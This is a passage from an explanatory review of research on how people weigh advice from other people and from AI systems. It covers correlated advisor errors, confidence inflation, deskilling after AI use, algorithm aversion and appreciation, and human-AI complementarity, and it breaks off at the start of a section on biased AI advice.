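In *Do we prefer consensual advice*, a dissertation with six studies, Wanzel (2019) found that people favoured dependent advice only when deciding how much weight to give it. When they could choose which advice to receive, they picked the more accurate kind, however consistent it was. An organisation might therefore do better to have judges choose their advisors than to give them a set of opinions with a warning attached.

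The thesis chapter *Psychology of advisor choice* explains why trusting people who agree with us can work even without feedback. If a judge gets 70% of yes-or-no questions right and errors are independent, an advisor who is right 80% of the time will agree with the judge on 62% of questions, and one who is right 60% of the time will agree on 54%. Over many questions, the judge can therefore identify the better advisor by how often they agree. But an advisor who shares the judge's mistakes will agree even more often without being any more accurate.

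A tester can check for shared errors by asking the advisors questions with known answers and counting how often they are all wrong together. Three independent advisors who are each right 70% of the time will all be wrong on 2.7% of yes-or-no questions. If three advisors with the same accuracy are all wrong on 15%, they share many of their errors, and a judge should treat their agreement as closer to one opinion than three.

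### Several AI advisors at once

People can easily collect opinions from several AI systems, which may have learned from much the same data. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested what happens when people receive advice from one, three or five such systems. In the main study, 260 people recruited online in Japan each judged 50 cases in one of three tasks. They used a short profile to predict whether someone earned over $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet a partner again.

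Participants answered first, read each AI's prediction with a short explanation written by a language model, and then gave a final answer. The AIs were simple models called decision trees, and the researchers picked only trees that were right on exactly 35 of the 50 cases. Participants' first answers were right 64% of the time.

People were more accurate with three AIs than with one in two of the tasks. In the income task, they were right 73.7% of the time on average with three AIs and 70.6% with one. In the dating task, median accuracy was 68% with three and 64% with one. The number of AIs made no significant difference in the reoffending task, and five AIs were not significantly better than one in any task.

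Tsuchiya and Baba think five opinions confused people, particularly when the opinions split three to two. The AIs' errors may also have been too similar for additional AIs to help. If the errors had been independent, the majority of three would have been right in 78% of cases and the majority of five in 84%, but all the trees had learned from the same 500 cases. Each task had only about 30 people per panel size, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest gain from the fourth and fifth AI.

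Participants followed a panel of three AIs much more when it was unanimous than when it was split. The table shows how often participants switched when their first answer differed from the panel's majority.

| Task | Panel of three | Switched when the majority was right | Switched when the majority was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Unanimous | 90% | 79% |
| Income | Split two to one | 46% | 40% |
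| Reoffending | Unanimous | 54% | 58% |
| Reoffending | Split two to one | 31% | 25% |
| Dating | Unanimous | 59% | 68% |
| Dating | Split two to one | 37% | 35% |

In the income task, participants who had started with the right answer gave it up 79% of the time when all three AIs were wrong. Tsuchiya and Baba recommend showing dissenting opinions, because a single dissenter made people less likely to follow a wrong majority. However, it reduced their likelihood of following a right majority by about as much. Participants seem to have responded to how many AIs agreed, with little ability to tell good advice from bad. Few people would have seen many panels that were unanimous, wrong and in disagreement with them, so the small differences between the last two columns mean little.

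Following a unanimous panel was still a good policy on average, because the AIs were more accurate when they all agreed. Participants' confidence rose after unanimous advice and fell when a panel of three was split. In the dating task, for example, it rose from 3.86 to 4.26 on a scale from 0 to 6 when the panel agreed, and fell from 3.58 to 3.36 when it didn't. These changes are in a sensible direction, but they also leave people most certain when the AIs all make the same mistake.

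In a second study, the researchers gave three AIs human faces, names and a conversational tone. This made no significant difference to accuracy or to how often people followed the advice.

### Confidence that rises without accuracy

A single good advisor can also make a judge too confident. Soll, Palley and Rader (2022), in *The Bad Thing About Good Advice*, point out that researchers usually ask only for a best guess, although people also have a sense of how likely other answers are. Someone who estimates a distance at 1,000 kilometres may think anything from 800 to 1,200 is quite possible. If a good advisor says 1,010, the judge may keep the estimate of 1,000 but now think the answer must be between 900 and 1,100. The weight of advice is then 0, even though the advice has made the judge much more certain.

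Soll and colleagues therefore measured how much advice changed the whole range of answers people thought likely. When a high-quality advisor largely agreed with someone's first opinion, that person's best guess and its accuracy barely changed, but their confidence rose significantly. They conclude that people take more advice than researchers have generally suspected. They warn that this isn't always good, because most people are already overconfident.

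Some extra confidence is justified when an independent advisor agrees. For example, suppose a judge's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and the judge gives ranges of 10 either side of each estimate, believing that they contain the truth 90% of the time. They actually contain it only 68% of the time. If an equally good advisor with independent errors gives the same estimate, the standard deviation of the error falls to about 7, so the same range would contain the truth 84% of the time. If the judge then narrows the range to 7 either side, it would again contain the truth only 68% of the time.

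The judge in this example used the advice reasonably and is exactly as overconfident as before. Overconfidence gets worse if the judge narrows the range further or if the two people's errors are correlated. At a correlation of 0.5, the typical error of a confirmed answer is 8.7, and a range of 7 on either side of it contains the truth only 58% of the time.

The usual experiments are badly suited to finding this problem, because researchers calculating the weight people give advice have to leave out questions on which the advice exactly matches the first estimate, and confidence should rise most on those questions. A tester should ask for a range or a probability before and after the cue, and check how often the truth falls inside the range, or how often the answers people called 80% certain were right. An average confidence score is less useful because it can't show whether a rise was justified.

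Talking to other people can raise confidence without improving judgement. Heath and Gonzalez (1995), in *Interaction with others increases decision confidence*, ran three studies in which people talked to others and then made a decision alone. In the two studies that used sports predictions, talking made people more confident, but their predictions were no more accurate and they were no better at knowing which ones were likely to be right.

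People also learned surprisingly little from disagreement. In traditional scenarios from research on group discussion, some participants met only people who disagreed with their choice. These participants often kept their choice and became no less confident in it.

Heath and Gonzalez think that conversation mainly makes people explain their choice, and that explaining it convinces them. In their third study, people became more confident after building a case for their position without talking to anyone. They call this a preliminary test, but testers can use the same task as a control. If people who write down their reasons become as confident as people who consult an advisor, the advisor's information did not cause the rise.

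Discussion sometimes improves accuracy. Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2015), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, asked people to estimate quantities such as the height of the tallest building or the percentage of American deaths due to heart attacks. Some participants then discussed the questions online before everyone gave a second, independent estimate. Discussion made the estimates more accurate.

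The type of question probably explains much of the difference. If someone is off by 300 metres on the height of a building, moving part of the way towards almost any reasonable number from another person will reduce the error. Two sports fans who discuss which team will win may already know the same facts, and they can't settle on an answer between the two teams. Discussion is therefore most likely to raise confidence without improving accuracy when people have similar information and have to pick one of a few options, as they do in many meetings.

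Confidence also affects what people do after the judgement. A judge who is too sure may stop looking for more evidence or stake too much on the answer, as participants in the calorie experiment did with their bets. If the judge cannot check further or change the stakes, a rise in confidence does much less harm.

### Learning from advice

A cue for one question can change how a judge answers the next. Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt argue that most research on advice has overlooked this because it compares first and final answers to the same question. In three experiments, they tested whether people's first estimates improve after they get advice on other questions of the same kind.

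In the first experiment, 189 students estimated flight distances between European capitals. On 10 practice questions, everyone answered twice without advice. On the next 20, one group again answered twice without advice. The other two groups gave a first estimate, saw an earlier participant's estimate, and then answered again. One of these groups saw estimates from the same participant throughout, and the other saw a different participant's estimate on each question. Nobody learned the right answers or how accurate the advisors were. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the true distance.

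| Group | First estimates, practice | First estimates, last 20 questions | Final estimates, last 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Same advisor each time | 60% | 49% | 44% |
| Different advisor each time | 66% | 46% | 41% |

Only the students who received advice became better at making estimates by themselves. The most likely reason is that the advice showed them the right scale. Someone who keeps seeing estimates lower than their own may realise that Europe is smaller than they thought, which helps them estimate distances that no advisor has mentioned.

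Most of the benefit of the advice came from this learning. Students with advice finished 28 percentage points more accurate than students without it, but only 5 of those points came from revising an estimate after seeing the advice for that question. A tester who compared first and final estimates would have missed the other 23 points.

First estimates are therefore a poor measure of unaided judgement once a judge has seen a few cues, which is another reason to include a separate group that never sees any. This could affect the calorie experiment, where students saw other people's guesses straight after making each of their own. If seeing those guesses had already improved their later first guesses, the fall from 91.2 to 76.2 calories is smaller than the full benefit of seeing them.

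The gain depends heavily on how inaccurate people are at first. The worst student in the distance experiment was off by 458% on average, and errors that large strongly affect the averages in the table. Advice helped largely by preventing wild estimates. Among students with advice, 64% were more accurate on the later questions than in the practice phase, compared with 55% of those without it. When judge and advisor already understand a task equally well, there may be little to learn.

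The other two experiments varied the quality of the advice. When guessing weights, students without advice were off by 199% on average. First estimates were off by 84% for students whose advisor was the best of the 61 and by 120% for those whose advisor was in the middle. With the worst advisor, they were off by 235%, which was not significantly different from having no advice. In the third experiment, which used distances again, first estimates became more accurate for 84% of the students with the best advisor and 55% of those with the worst. It made no significant difference whether students knew how good their advisor was.

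People thus seem to learn from reasonable advice and mostly ignore a terrible advisor's example. The evidence that they ignore terrible advisors is weaker, because the groups in the weight task had only about 33 students each and varied a great deal. A moderately biased advisor could do more harm than an absurd one, because students would be less likely to notice the bias and could adopt it.

In all three experiments, students were still receiving advice when the researchers measured their first estimates. The experiments don't show whether the improvement would have lasted after the advisor left, or until the next day.

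### Losing skill after help from AI

The best-known evidence that a cue can damage later unaided judgement comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that had started to use an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

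The researchers looked only at examinations without AI. In the three months before the AI system arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of 648 patients. The researchers suggest that doctors who got used to the system became less attentive without it.

This was an observational study, so something else may have changed at the same time, such as the mix of patients or the doctors' workload. That possibility is worth taking seriously because doctors using the system found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was also less than they had found without it a few months earlier. Loss of skill alone would not obviously explain this, unless the system helped very little. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. The study gives good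 reason to keep checking doctors' unaided performance, but it doesn't settle whether AI caused the fall.

Randomised experiments with learners provide firmer evidence of harm, though of a different kind. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, studied nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. During maths practice, some classes could use an ordinary chatbot, some could use a version that gave hints written with teachers' help, and some had only their books. Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than those with only books, and students with the hints did 127% better. On a later exam without AI, the hints group did about as well as those who had only books, and the ordinary chatbot group did 17% worse.

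In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 programmers completed tasks with a software library that was new to them. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50% on a later quiz about the library, compared with 67% for those who worked without one. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks.

The students and programmers had not yet acquired the skill, so they could not lose it. The AI did some of the work through which they would have learned. The doctors in Poland already had the skill, so a fall in their unaided performance would be a loss. Studies of learners need a control group that practised without help, because learners' scores can improve over time and still be lower than they would have been. For experts, it is more useful to compare their performance with their own earlier results, and to include a control group that never had the cue to rule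 out other causes.

Whether people learn or lose skill probably depends on whether they still do the work themselves. The students who guessed distances had to give an estimate before each piece of advice, then saw how far apart the two were. The chatbot users could ask for the solution without trying. A doctor who watches the screen with the marks switched on never finds out which growths they would have missed. The hints that did no harm in Turkey also left the students to solve the problem. These results favour having people make their own judgement before they see the cue if they will later have to work without it. But none of these experiments varied the order, and they also differed in the task, the kind of help and how long people had it.

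The content of the cue may also matter. Advice on one distance helps people estimate the next because both estimates depend on the same sense of scale, which a person can pick up from a few numbers, but the solution to one equation does not show a student how to solve another.

The best way to check for an effect on unaided judgement is to have judges answer new questions without the cue after a period of use, ideally some weeks later, and compare them with people who have worked on the same number of questions without a cue. This takes many cases when outcomes are rare or variable. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, a researcher needs about 820 examinations in each period, even if the patients are otherwise alike. A doctor who does a few hundred examinations a year would not notice such a fall in their own results, so a hospital would have to keep a random share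 of examinations free of AI and pool the results across its doctors.

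## How far people follow advice from an algorithm

People typically move their estimates about a third of the way towards another person's. They could move more or less towards an algorithm's, depending on why they discount advice. If they do so because they can't see the advisor's reasons, they should discount an algorithm's advice at least as much, since few people know how it reached its answer. But if they do so because they think they are better than the average stranger, they may discount an algorithm's advice less.

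Researchers have found evidence of both *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to use an algorithm, and *algorithm appreciation*, a tendency to give its advice more weight than a person's. An algorithm can be anything from a simple equation to a language model.

### History: statistical models as advisors, 1995 to 2019

In *Judgemental adjustment of initial forecasts*, Lim and O'Connor (1995) ran three experiments in which people made a forecast, saw a statistical one and could then adjust their own. People had considerable difficulty giving the statistical forecasts more weight than their own, and the problem got worse over time. Software designed to support the decision did not help. According to Treffenstädt, people discounted the statistical forecasts even when these were better than their own and they had learned the outcomes.

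People may also ignore a model completely. In Sieck and Arkes (2005), *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, participants used five pieces of information to judge whether a prospective juror favoured physician-assisted suicide. They could look at the answers of an equation that was right 77% of the time, but they seldom did. They were less accurate than the equation and highly overconfident.

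Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people turn against a model after seeing it make mistakes. In the first of their five studies, 361 people played business school admissions officers. They predicted how well past students had done compared with their classmates, using information such as test scores and essay quality. The researchers had built a statistical model from the same kind of data.

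One group first saw 15 of the model's forecasts alongside the true results. A second group made 15 forecasts and saw how those turned out, a third did both, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students.

People who had seen the model's forecasts chose it significantly less often than people who hadn't. This cost them money, because the model's forecasts would have earned an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for their own. Across all five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better than the human, yet they were among the least likely to choose it. Seeing a person's mistakes did not make people significantly less likely to choose the person.

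The model in the admissions task was not very good. Its average error was about 23 percentiles, compared with 25 for always guessing 50 if students' results are spread evenly from 0 to 100. People had reason to be disappointed, but they were wrong to think they would do better, since their own average error was about 27. Disappointment is a weaker explanation for the two studies in which people ranked American states by number of airline passengers. The model's rankings were off by about 4 places out of 50 and people's by about 8, yet seeing the model's forecasts still made people less likely to choose it.

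Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, measured how far people followed advice. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, then gave them all the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound below the true figure. Some read that an algorithm had calculated it from past participants' estimates, and others that it was the average of those estimates. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm took an average.

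People gave the advice an average weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from people. The other two tasks had similar results:

| Task | Weight when labelled "algorithm" | Weight when labelled as other people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing a man's weight | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Predicting a song's place in the charts | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predicting whether a stranger would find someone attractive | 0.38 | 0.26 |

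Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the attraction result. On average, the researchers expected people to give more weight to human advice.

People still gave the algorithm's advice less than half the weight. In the meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues, people gave a weight of 0.48 to advisors whose descriptions suggested good advice, so calling an advisor an algorithm seems to have roughly the same effect as describing it favourably.

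### Why the results differ

The two best-known papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues object to other researchers citing the 2015 paper as evidence that people distrust algorithms in general. They point out that before seeing any results, participants in the 2015 studies preferred the model or were indifferent. Logg's own participants never saw the algorithm make a mistake. People may therefore start out trusting an algorithm and lose that trust when they see its errors.

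Whether people follow an algorithm also depends on whether the alternative is their own judgement or another person's. Logg and colleagues gave 403 people the airline task, without showing them any past forecasts. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose to have the algorithm's estimate determine their bonus, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own estimate. The two groups were about equally confident in the algorithm, but people had more confidence in their own estimates than in a stranger's, which seems to explain the difference.

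Much of what looks like distrust of machines may therefore be ordinary egocentric discounting. A study can separate the two only if it also includes a human advisor, and Lim and O'Connor's participants compared the statistical forecasts only with their own. The same question arises in medicine, where clinicians often prefer their own judgement to a statistical algorithm. *Advice taking in medical decision making* (Kostopoulou, 2026) examines this preference using research on egocentric discounting.

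How far people follow a model also depends on whether they can adjust their own estimate or must choose between it and the model's. Suppose someone thinks their own estimate deserves 55% of the weight and the model's 45%. If they can adjust, they will move almost halfway towards the model's estimate, but if they have to choose, they will choose their own and the model will have no influence. A researcher could report appreciation in the first case and aversion in the second, although the person's opinion of the model is the same. In the 2015 studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human.

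In three studies with paid forecasting tasks, reported in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found that people would use an algorithm they knew to be imperfect if they could modify its forecasts even slightly. People who refuse to hand over a decision may therefore accept most of an algorithm's answer if they can keep some control.

Experts also give less weight to advice from algorithms, though perhaps only because they give less weight to any advice. Logg and colleagues compared 70 national security professionals with 301 members of the public on four questions, including how likely Britain was to trigger its exit from the European Union by July 2017. The public gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to the same advice from people. The professionals gave little weight to either, and were less accurate than members of the public who received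 the algorithm's advice.

The two groups differed in more than expertise, since the professionals were older on average and 67 of the 70 were men. The study also used only three forecasts, and the advice on one of them was a 12% chance of an event that did happen. Ignoring that advice was the right decision, even if the professionals had no good reason to ignore it.

These studies cast some doubt on the idea that feedback would stop people from overrating themselves. Feedback on an algorithm shows people its errors, and they seem to judge it more harshly for these than they judge themselves for their own. Seeing both sets of errors side by side did not help in the 2015 studies. Showing people the average error for each might work better than showing them a series of individual errors.

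### Preferences and weights in recent studies

MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) describes a meta-analysis in which Jackson Lu and seven colleagues combined 163 studies, with over 82,000 reactions to AI in 93 kinds of decision. They found that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than a human and the task doesn't call for personal treatment. People tend to favour AI for detecting fraud, for example, and to resist it for therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis.

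This fits most of Logg's results, perhaps even the one on attraction. Although attraction seems personal, participants were predicting a stranger's taste. They might have been less willing to let an algorithm judge their own.

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a slight average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation. They argue that consumers' resistance depends strongly on the context, is changing quickly and often comes from how researchers study it. Their average from two decades of experiments is therefore a poor guide to how people will treat a current language model.

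Attitudes may also be a poor guide to what people do with advice. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis on generative AI that separates people who only evaluate advice from people who must decide whether to follow it. The meta-analysis found a strong "human superiority effect" among those who had to decide.

*Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice* tested whether people follow the kind of advice they say they prefer. Participants forecasting geopolitical events said they preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics. In a second study, participants said they preferred a combination of the two on any subject. But these preferences had no effect on how far the advice persuaded them. They responded mainly to how close the advice was to their own belief and how confident the advisor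 was compared with them.

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants discussed a donation decision with either a language model or another person. They preferred the model's advice, but final donations did not differ between the two groups, or from those of a third group that received no advice.

Everyone who talked to the model knew what it was, but only 64% of those who talked to a person believed it was a person. People who wrongly thought they had talked to a machine could have hidden a real difference between the groups, but the main results were the same when the researchers left them out. The group without advice is useful because equal donations alone could have meant that both advisors were equally persuasive.

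### One experiment, two measures

In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) measured how far people adjust a forecast in response to advice from AI and humans. As part of a university assignment, 69 people played a city manager. They forecast figures such as the number of applications for a grant programme, then saw a recommendation and revised their forecast. The recommendation came from "enterprise AI" (the city's own decision-support system), "personal AI" (an outside assistant) or a human expert. The researchers had written all the numbers in advance.

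They calculated the weight on advice in two ways:

| Source of the advice | Single weight fitted to all rounds | Average of participants' own weights |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.44 |

By the first measure, people relied most on the enterprise AI. By the second, they relied most on the human expert.

The fitted weight depends more on rounds where the advice was far from the first forecast. Suppose someone moves 2 units towards advice that is 10 away, then 70 units towards advice that is 100 away. The two weights, 0.2 and 0.7, average 0.45, but a single weight fitted to both rounds would be about 0.7. The gap between the columns therefore suggests that people gave more weight to advice that was far from their own forecast. In the experiments on distances between capitals, by contrast, the weight fell slowly as the advice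 got further away, once it was more than a little way off.

Neither column is good evidence that people treat AI and human advisors differently. The ranges of uncertainty around the fitted weights mostly overlap, from 0.42 to 0.79 for the enterprise AI and from 0.37 to 0.71 for the expert. Everyone also saw the sources in the same order, with different tasks for each, so the order or the tasks could also explain a difference. Someone who saw only the first column could easily report that people trust a company's AI more than an expert. The second column is closer to the usual weight of advice, with figures a little above the typical third.

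When both AIs gave advice, people on average gave 35% of the weight in their final forecast to their own view, 37% to the enterprise AI's forecast and 28% to the personal AI's. The two AIs' combined weight of 65% was about the same as the enterprise AI's weight when it was the only advisor.

These weights apply only to advice that people have seen. In later rounds, participants had to type a code within a few seconds to see the personal AI's advice. They obtained it in 51% of rounds when the code had four characters and in 25% when it had ten. Some tried but ran out of time, and 20 of the 69 participants did not see the advice in any of these ten rounds. An organisation that measures only the weight people give to advice on the screen will overestimate the influence of a tool that takes effort to open.

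### The same advice with a different label

Susanne Gaube and colleagues showed 223 physicians eight chest X-rays with diagnostic advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human radiologist. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, the label only marginally affected how the physicians rated the quality of the advice. Gaube and colleagues found no convincing evidence of either algorithm aversion or algorithm appreciation.

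But the physicians who were not radiologists diagnosed 5.66% more accurately when the advice carried the AI label, a difference that was only just statistically significant. The radiologists' gain of 3.41% could have been due to chance. The non-radiologists may have followed advice labelled as AI more often without thinking it was any better. Asking people what they think of advice is therefore a poor substitute for recording their answers before and after they see it.

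### AI that sometimes declines to advise

An AI system can also withhold advice, for example when it is likely to be wrong. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested whether people take the rest of its advice more seriously when it does this. They gave 455 people eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Everyone answered, saw the AI's response and could then change their answer.

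One group read that the AI would give advice only when it judged that advice would be useful. On two of the first six decisions, this group saw the message "No advice available." The other group received advice every time. On the last two decisions, everyone received advice, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the option the AI recommended.

| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
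|---|---|---|
| Rated their own financial skill highly (top 30%) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

People who thought of themselves as experts accepted more advice from the AI that sometimes declined to give any. Everyone else accepted slightly less, but that difference could be due to chance. The AI's advice was always sound and it declined at random, so better advice can't explain the result. Wolczynski and colleagues think that confident people find it tiring to keep comparing advice with their own view, and that an occasional break makes them more open to advice.

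Another possible explanation is that the benefit came from removing unhelpful advice. On the two decisions where the first group saw no advice, the AI recommended a particular good option to the second group, even to people who had already chosen another that was just as good. Confident people may have found this annoying and started to ignore the AI. Wolczynski and colleagues expect a real system of this kind to remove such unhelpful advice.

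Accepting more advice isn't always an improvement. On the last two decisions, the AI always recommended something other than the person's first choice, so some people who switched moved from one good option to another.

### What weight a better advisor deserves

A judge should move about halfway toward a peer's advice, a weight of about 0.5. Logg and colleagues tested how people use advice that deserves much more weight. They told some of 671 participants that their advice came from one person picked at random from a group of 314, and others that it came from an algorithm based on all 314 people's estimates. Participants gave the single person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's a weight of 0.34.

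The ideal weight on the single person's advice was 0.5, and people fell short of it by 0.26. The ideal weight on the algorithm's advice was almost 1, because a judge who is no better than the other 314 people holds only one of 315 equally good opinions. People fell short of that by 0.66. They relied more on the algorithm than on the person, which counts as algorithm appreciation, but they also underused the algorithm's advice much more.

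The formula for the best weight shows how quickly the right answer changes as the advisor improves. These figures assume that neither party is biased and that their errors are independent:

| Advisor's typical error compared with the judge's | Best weight on the advice |
|---|---|
| The same | 0.50 |
| Three-quarters as large | 0.64 |
| Half as large | 0.80 |
| A quarter as large | 0.94 |
| A tenth as large | 0.99 |

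By this standard, the weight of 0.45 that people gave the algorithm in the photograph task would be right for an advisor slightly less accurate than themselves. The model in the airline task made about half as much error as the participants, so they should have given it a weight of about 0.8, or more if its errors were positively correlated with theirs.

A judge who knows something the algorithm doesn't has a good reason to give their own answer more weight. For example, an admissions officer who knows that an applicant was ill during the exam should adjust a forecast based on the exam score. But people don't seem to be good at this. According to *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026), Balakrishnan and colleagues found that decision makers with private information weigh AI advice naively.

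Without such information, judges who move the usual third of the way toward the advice give up little accuracy when the advisor is a peer, but more as advisors improve. With an advisor who is never wrong, they still keep two-thirds of their original error.

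## What algorithmic advice does to accuracy

A person who gives too little weight to a good algorithm's advice can become more accurate but still be less accurate than the algorithm. Studies of algorithmic advice therefore need to compare the advised person with both the unaided person and the algorithm alone.

When a person does better with an algorithm than alone, researchers call the gain *augmentation*. When the two together do better than either does alone, they call it *complementarity* or *synergy*.

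### What researchers knew in 2024

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only papers that reported how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well the two did together, in enough detail to calculate the size of the differences. Their search found 5,126 papers, and the 74 that qualified contained 106 experiments and 370 comparisons. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so nearly all were judge-advisor systems with a machine as the advisor.

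The experiments scored performance in different ways, so Vaccaro and colleagues expressed every difference in standard deviations, using a measure called Hedges' *g*. A positive *g* means the person with AI did better than the baseline.

| Person with AI, compared with | Average effect (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
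| The better of the two, when that was the person | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, when that was the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The better of the two, in tasks of deciding | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, in tasks of creating | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

People did better with AI than without it, with an effect size of 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

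The gain over people alone is probably overstated, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that experiments without such a gain had gone unpublished. The results also varied enormously, so the averages are a poor guide to how any particular system will perform.

The strongest influence on the result was whether the person or the AI was better alone. One experiment in the collection shows this clearly because the interface and the AI's accuracy, 73%, were the same in each task. People looked for fake hotel reviews in one task and classified pictures of birds in another.

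| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who can't tell right advice from wrong, and follow it at some fixed rate, will score somewhere between their own unaided accuracy and the algorithm's. With the hotel reviews, people's scores fell in that range. If the person's and the algorithm's errors were independent, at least one of them was right on 88% of the reviews, so people could have gained a lot by knowing which to believe. With the birds, on the same assumption, at least one was right 95% of the time, and people achieved most of the possible gain.

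Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Egocentric discounting may also explain some of the pattern, since it loses more accuracy the better the advisor is. But discounting by itself could not have produced the 90% accuracy on the bird task, which was higher than either the people or the AI scored alone.

The difference between decision tasks and creative tasks was also statistically significant, although the gain in creative tasks could be due to chance. Only 34 of the 370 comparisons involved creating something. Vaccaro and colleagues think that writing a text or making an image divides naturally into parts, with the person supplying the idea and the AI filling in routine detail. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two. Only three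 experiments gave each partner a separate part of the task in advance. Their average result was positive (0.22), but far too uncertain to show whether dividing the work this way helps.

### What newer models have changed

Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative, and the 2024 paper recommended more work on generative AI for creative tasks. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026) repeated the analysis using only studies of generative AI. They had AI agents search for papers, read them and extract the numbers. A second agent, built on another company's model, rechecked the numbers from 30 papers and found no mistakes.

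The newer collection has 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier one. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53), but worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better (−0.35).

The second figure, −0.35, looks worse than the 2024 estimate of −0.23, but their ranges of uncertainty overlap considerably, and leaving out eight unusual experiments changes the second figure to −0.20. The shortfall seems to have persisted with generative AI, but the evidence doesn't show that it has grown.

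The second figure comes from only 171 of the comparisons, because most researchers never measured how well the AI did by itself. The rest, more than nine-tenths of the total, can show whether AI helps people but not whether people help the AI. The 171 may also differ from the others, since researchers probably find it easier to test the AI alone on questions with clear answers.

Two of the 2026 findings bear on how to use these systems. People gained more from AI when the AI alone outperformed them, which happened mostly in decision tasks. Combinations also did better by both standards when people and AI handled different parts of the work, as the three early experiments had suggested. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that they can't separate the effect of dividing the work from other features of the experiments, because researchers who divide the work may also choose tasks that are easy to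 divide.

### Why overriding the AI costs accuracy

On yes-or-no questions, a person who sees an AI's advice will be more accurate than the AI only if they reject more wrong answers than right ones. Each wrong answer they reject corrects an error, and each right answer they reject introduces one.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 240 people in Germany and Austria who had experience buying or evaluating used cars. Each participant saw 16 listings with photographs, specifications and an asking price, and judged whether the price was reasonable or too high. Three car experts had already decided the right answers. Each listing came with advice from GPT-5.1, a language model, and the researchers chose the listings so that the advice was right on exactly 12 of the 16.

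Participants gave a different answer from the AI on 30.5% of the listings. They rejected right advice on 20.8% of all listings and wrong advice on 9.7%, so overriding the AI introduced an error more than twice as often as it corrected one. On average, participants were right 63.9% of the time, but they would have been right 75% of the time if they had always followed the AI.

Participants had some ability to spot bad advice. They rejected 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice. Someone who rejected the same overall share at random would have scored about 60%. But right advice was three times as common as wrong advice, so to match the AI's accuracy, participants would have had to reject wrong advice at three times the rate of right advice, rather than about 1.4 times.

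This threshold rises quickly as the AI improves. For an AI with accuracy $p$ on yes-or-no questions, it is $p/(1-p)$:

| Accuracy of the AI | How much likelier a person must be to reject wrong advice than right advice, to match the AI |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 times |
| 75% | 3 times |
| 90% | 9 times |
| 95% | 19 times |

A person who is quite good at spotting errors can improve a mediocre AI's answers but make a very good AI's answers worse. When there are more than two possible answers, the person must be even better at spotting errors to improve on the AI, because they may replace a wrong answer with another wrong one.

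The experiment had no group without advice, so it can't show how much the AI improved people's judgement. Participants also saw the advice along with the listing, without first giving their own answer, so the researchers could count how often people departed from the advice but couldn't sort the cases into the four reliance outcomes.

### When the AI has a bias of its own

People may also reject an AI's advice because it seems biased toward one answer. Von Felten and colleagues tested this with 46 people in Britain who used a list of symptoms to decide whether a patient had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. The instructions described colds as the most common human disease and dengue as very rare in Europe.

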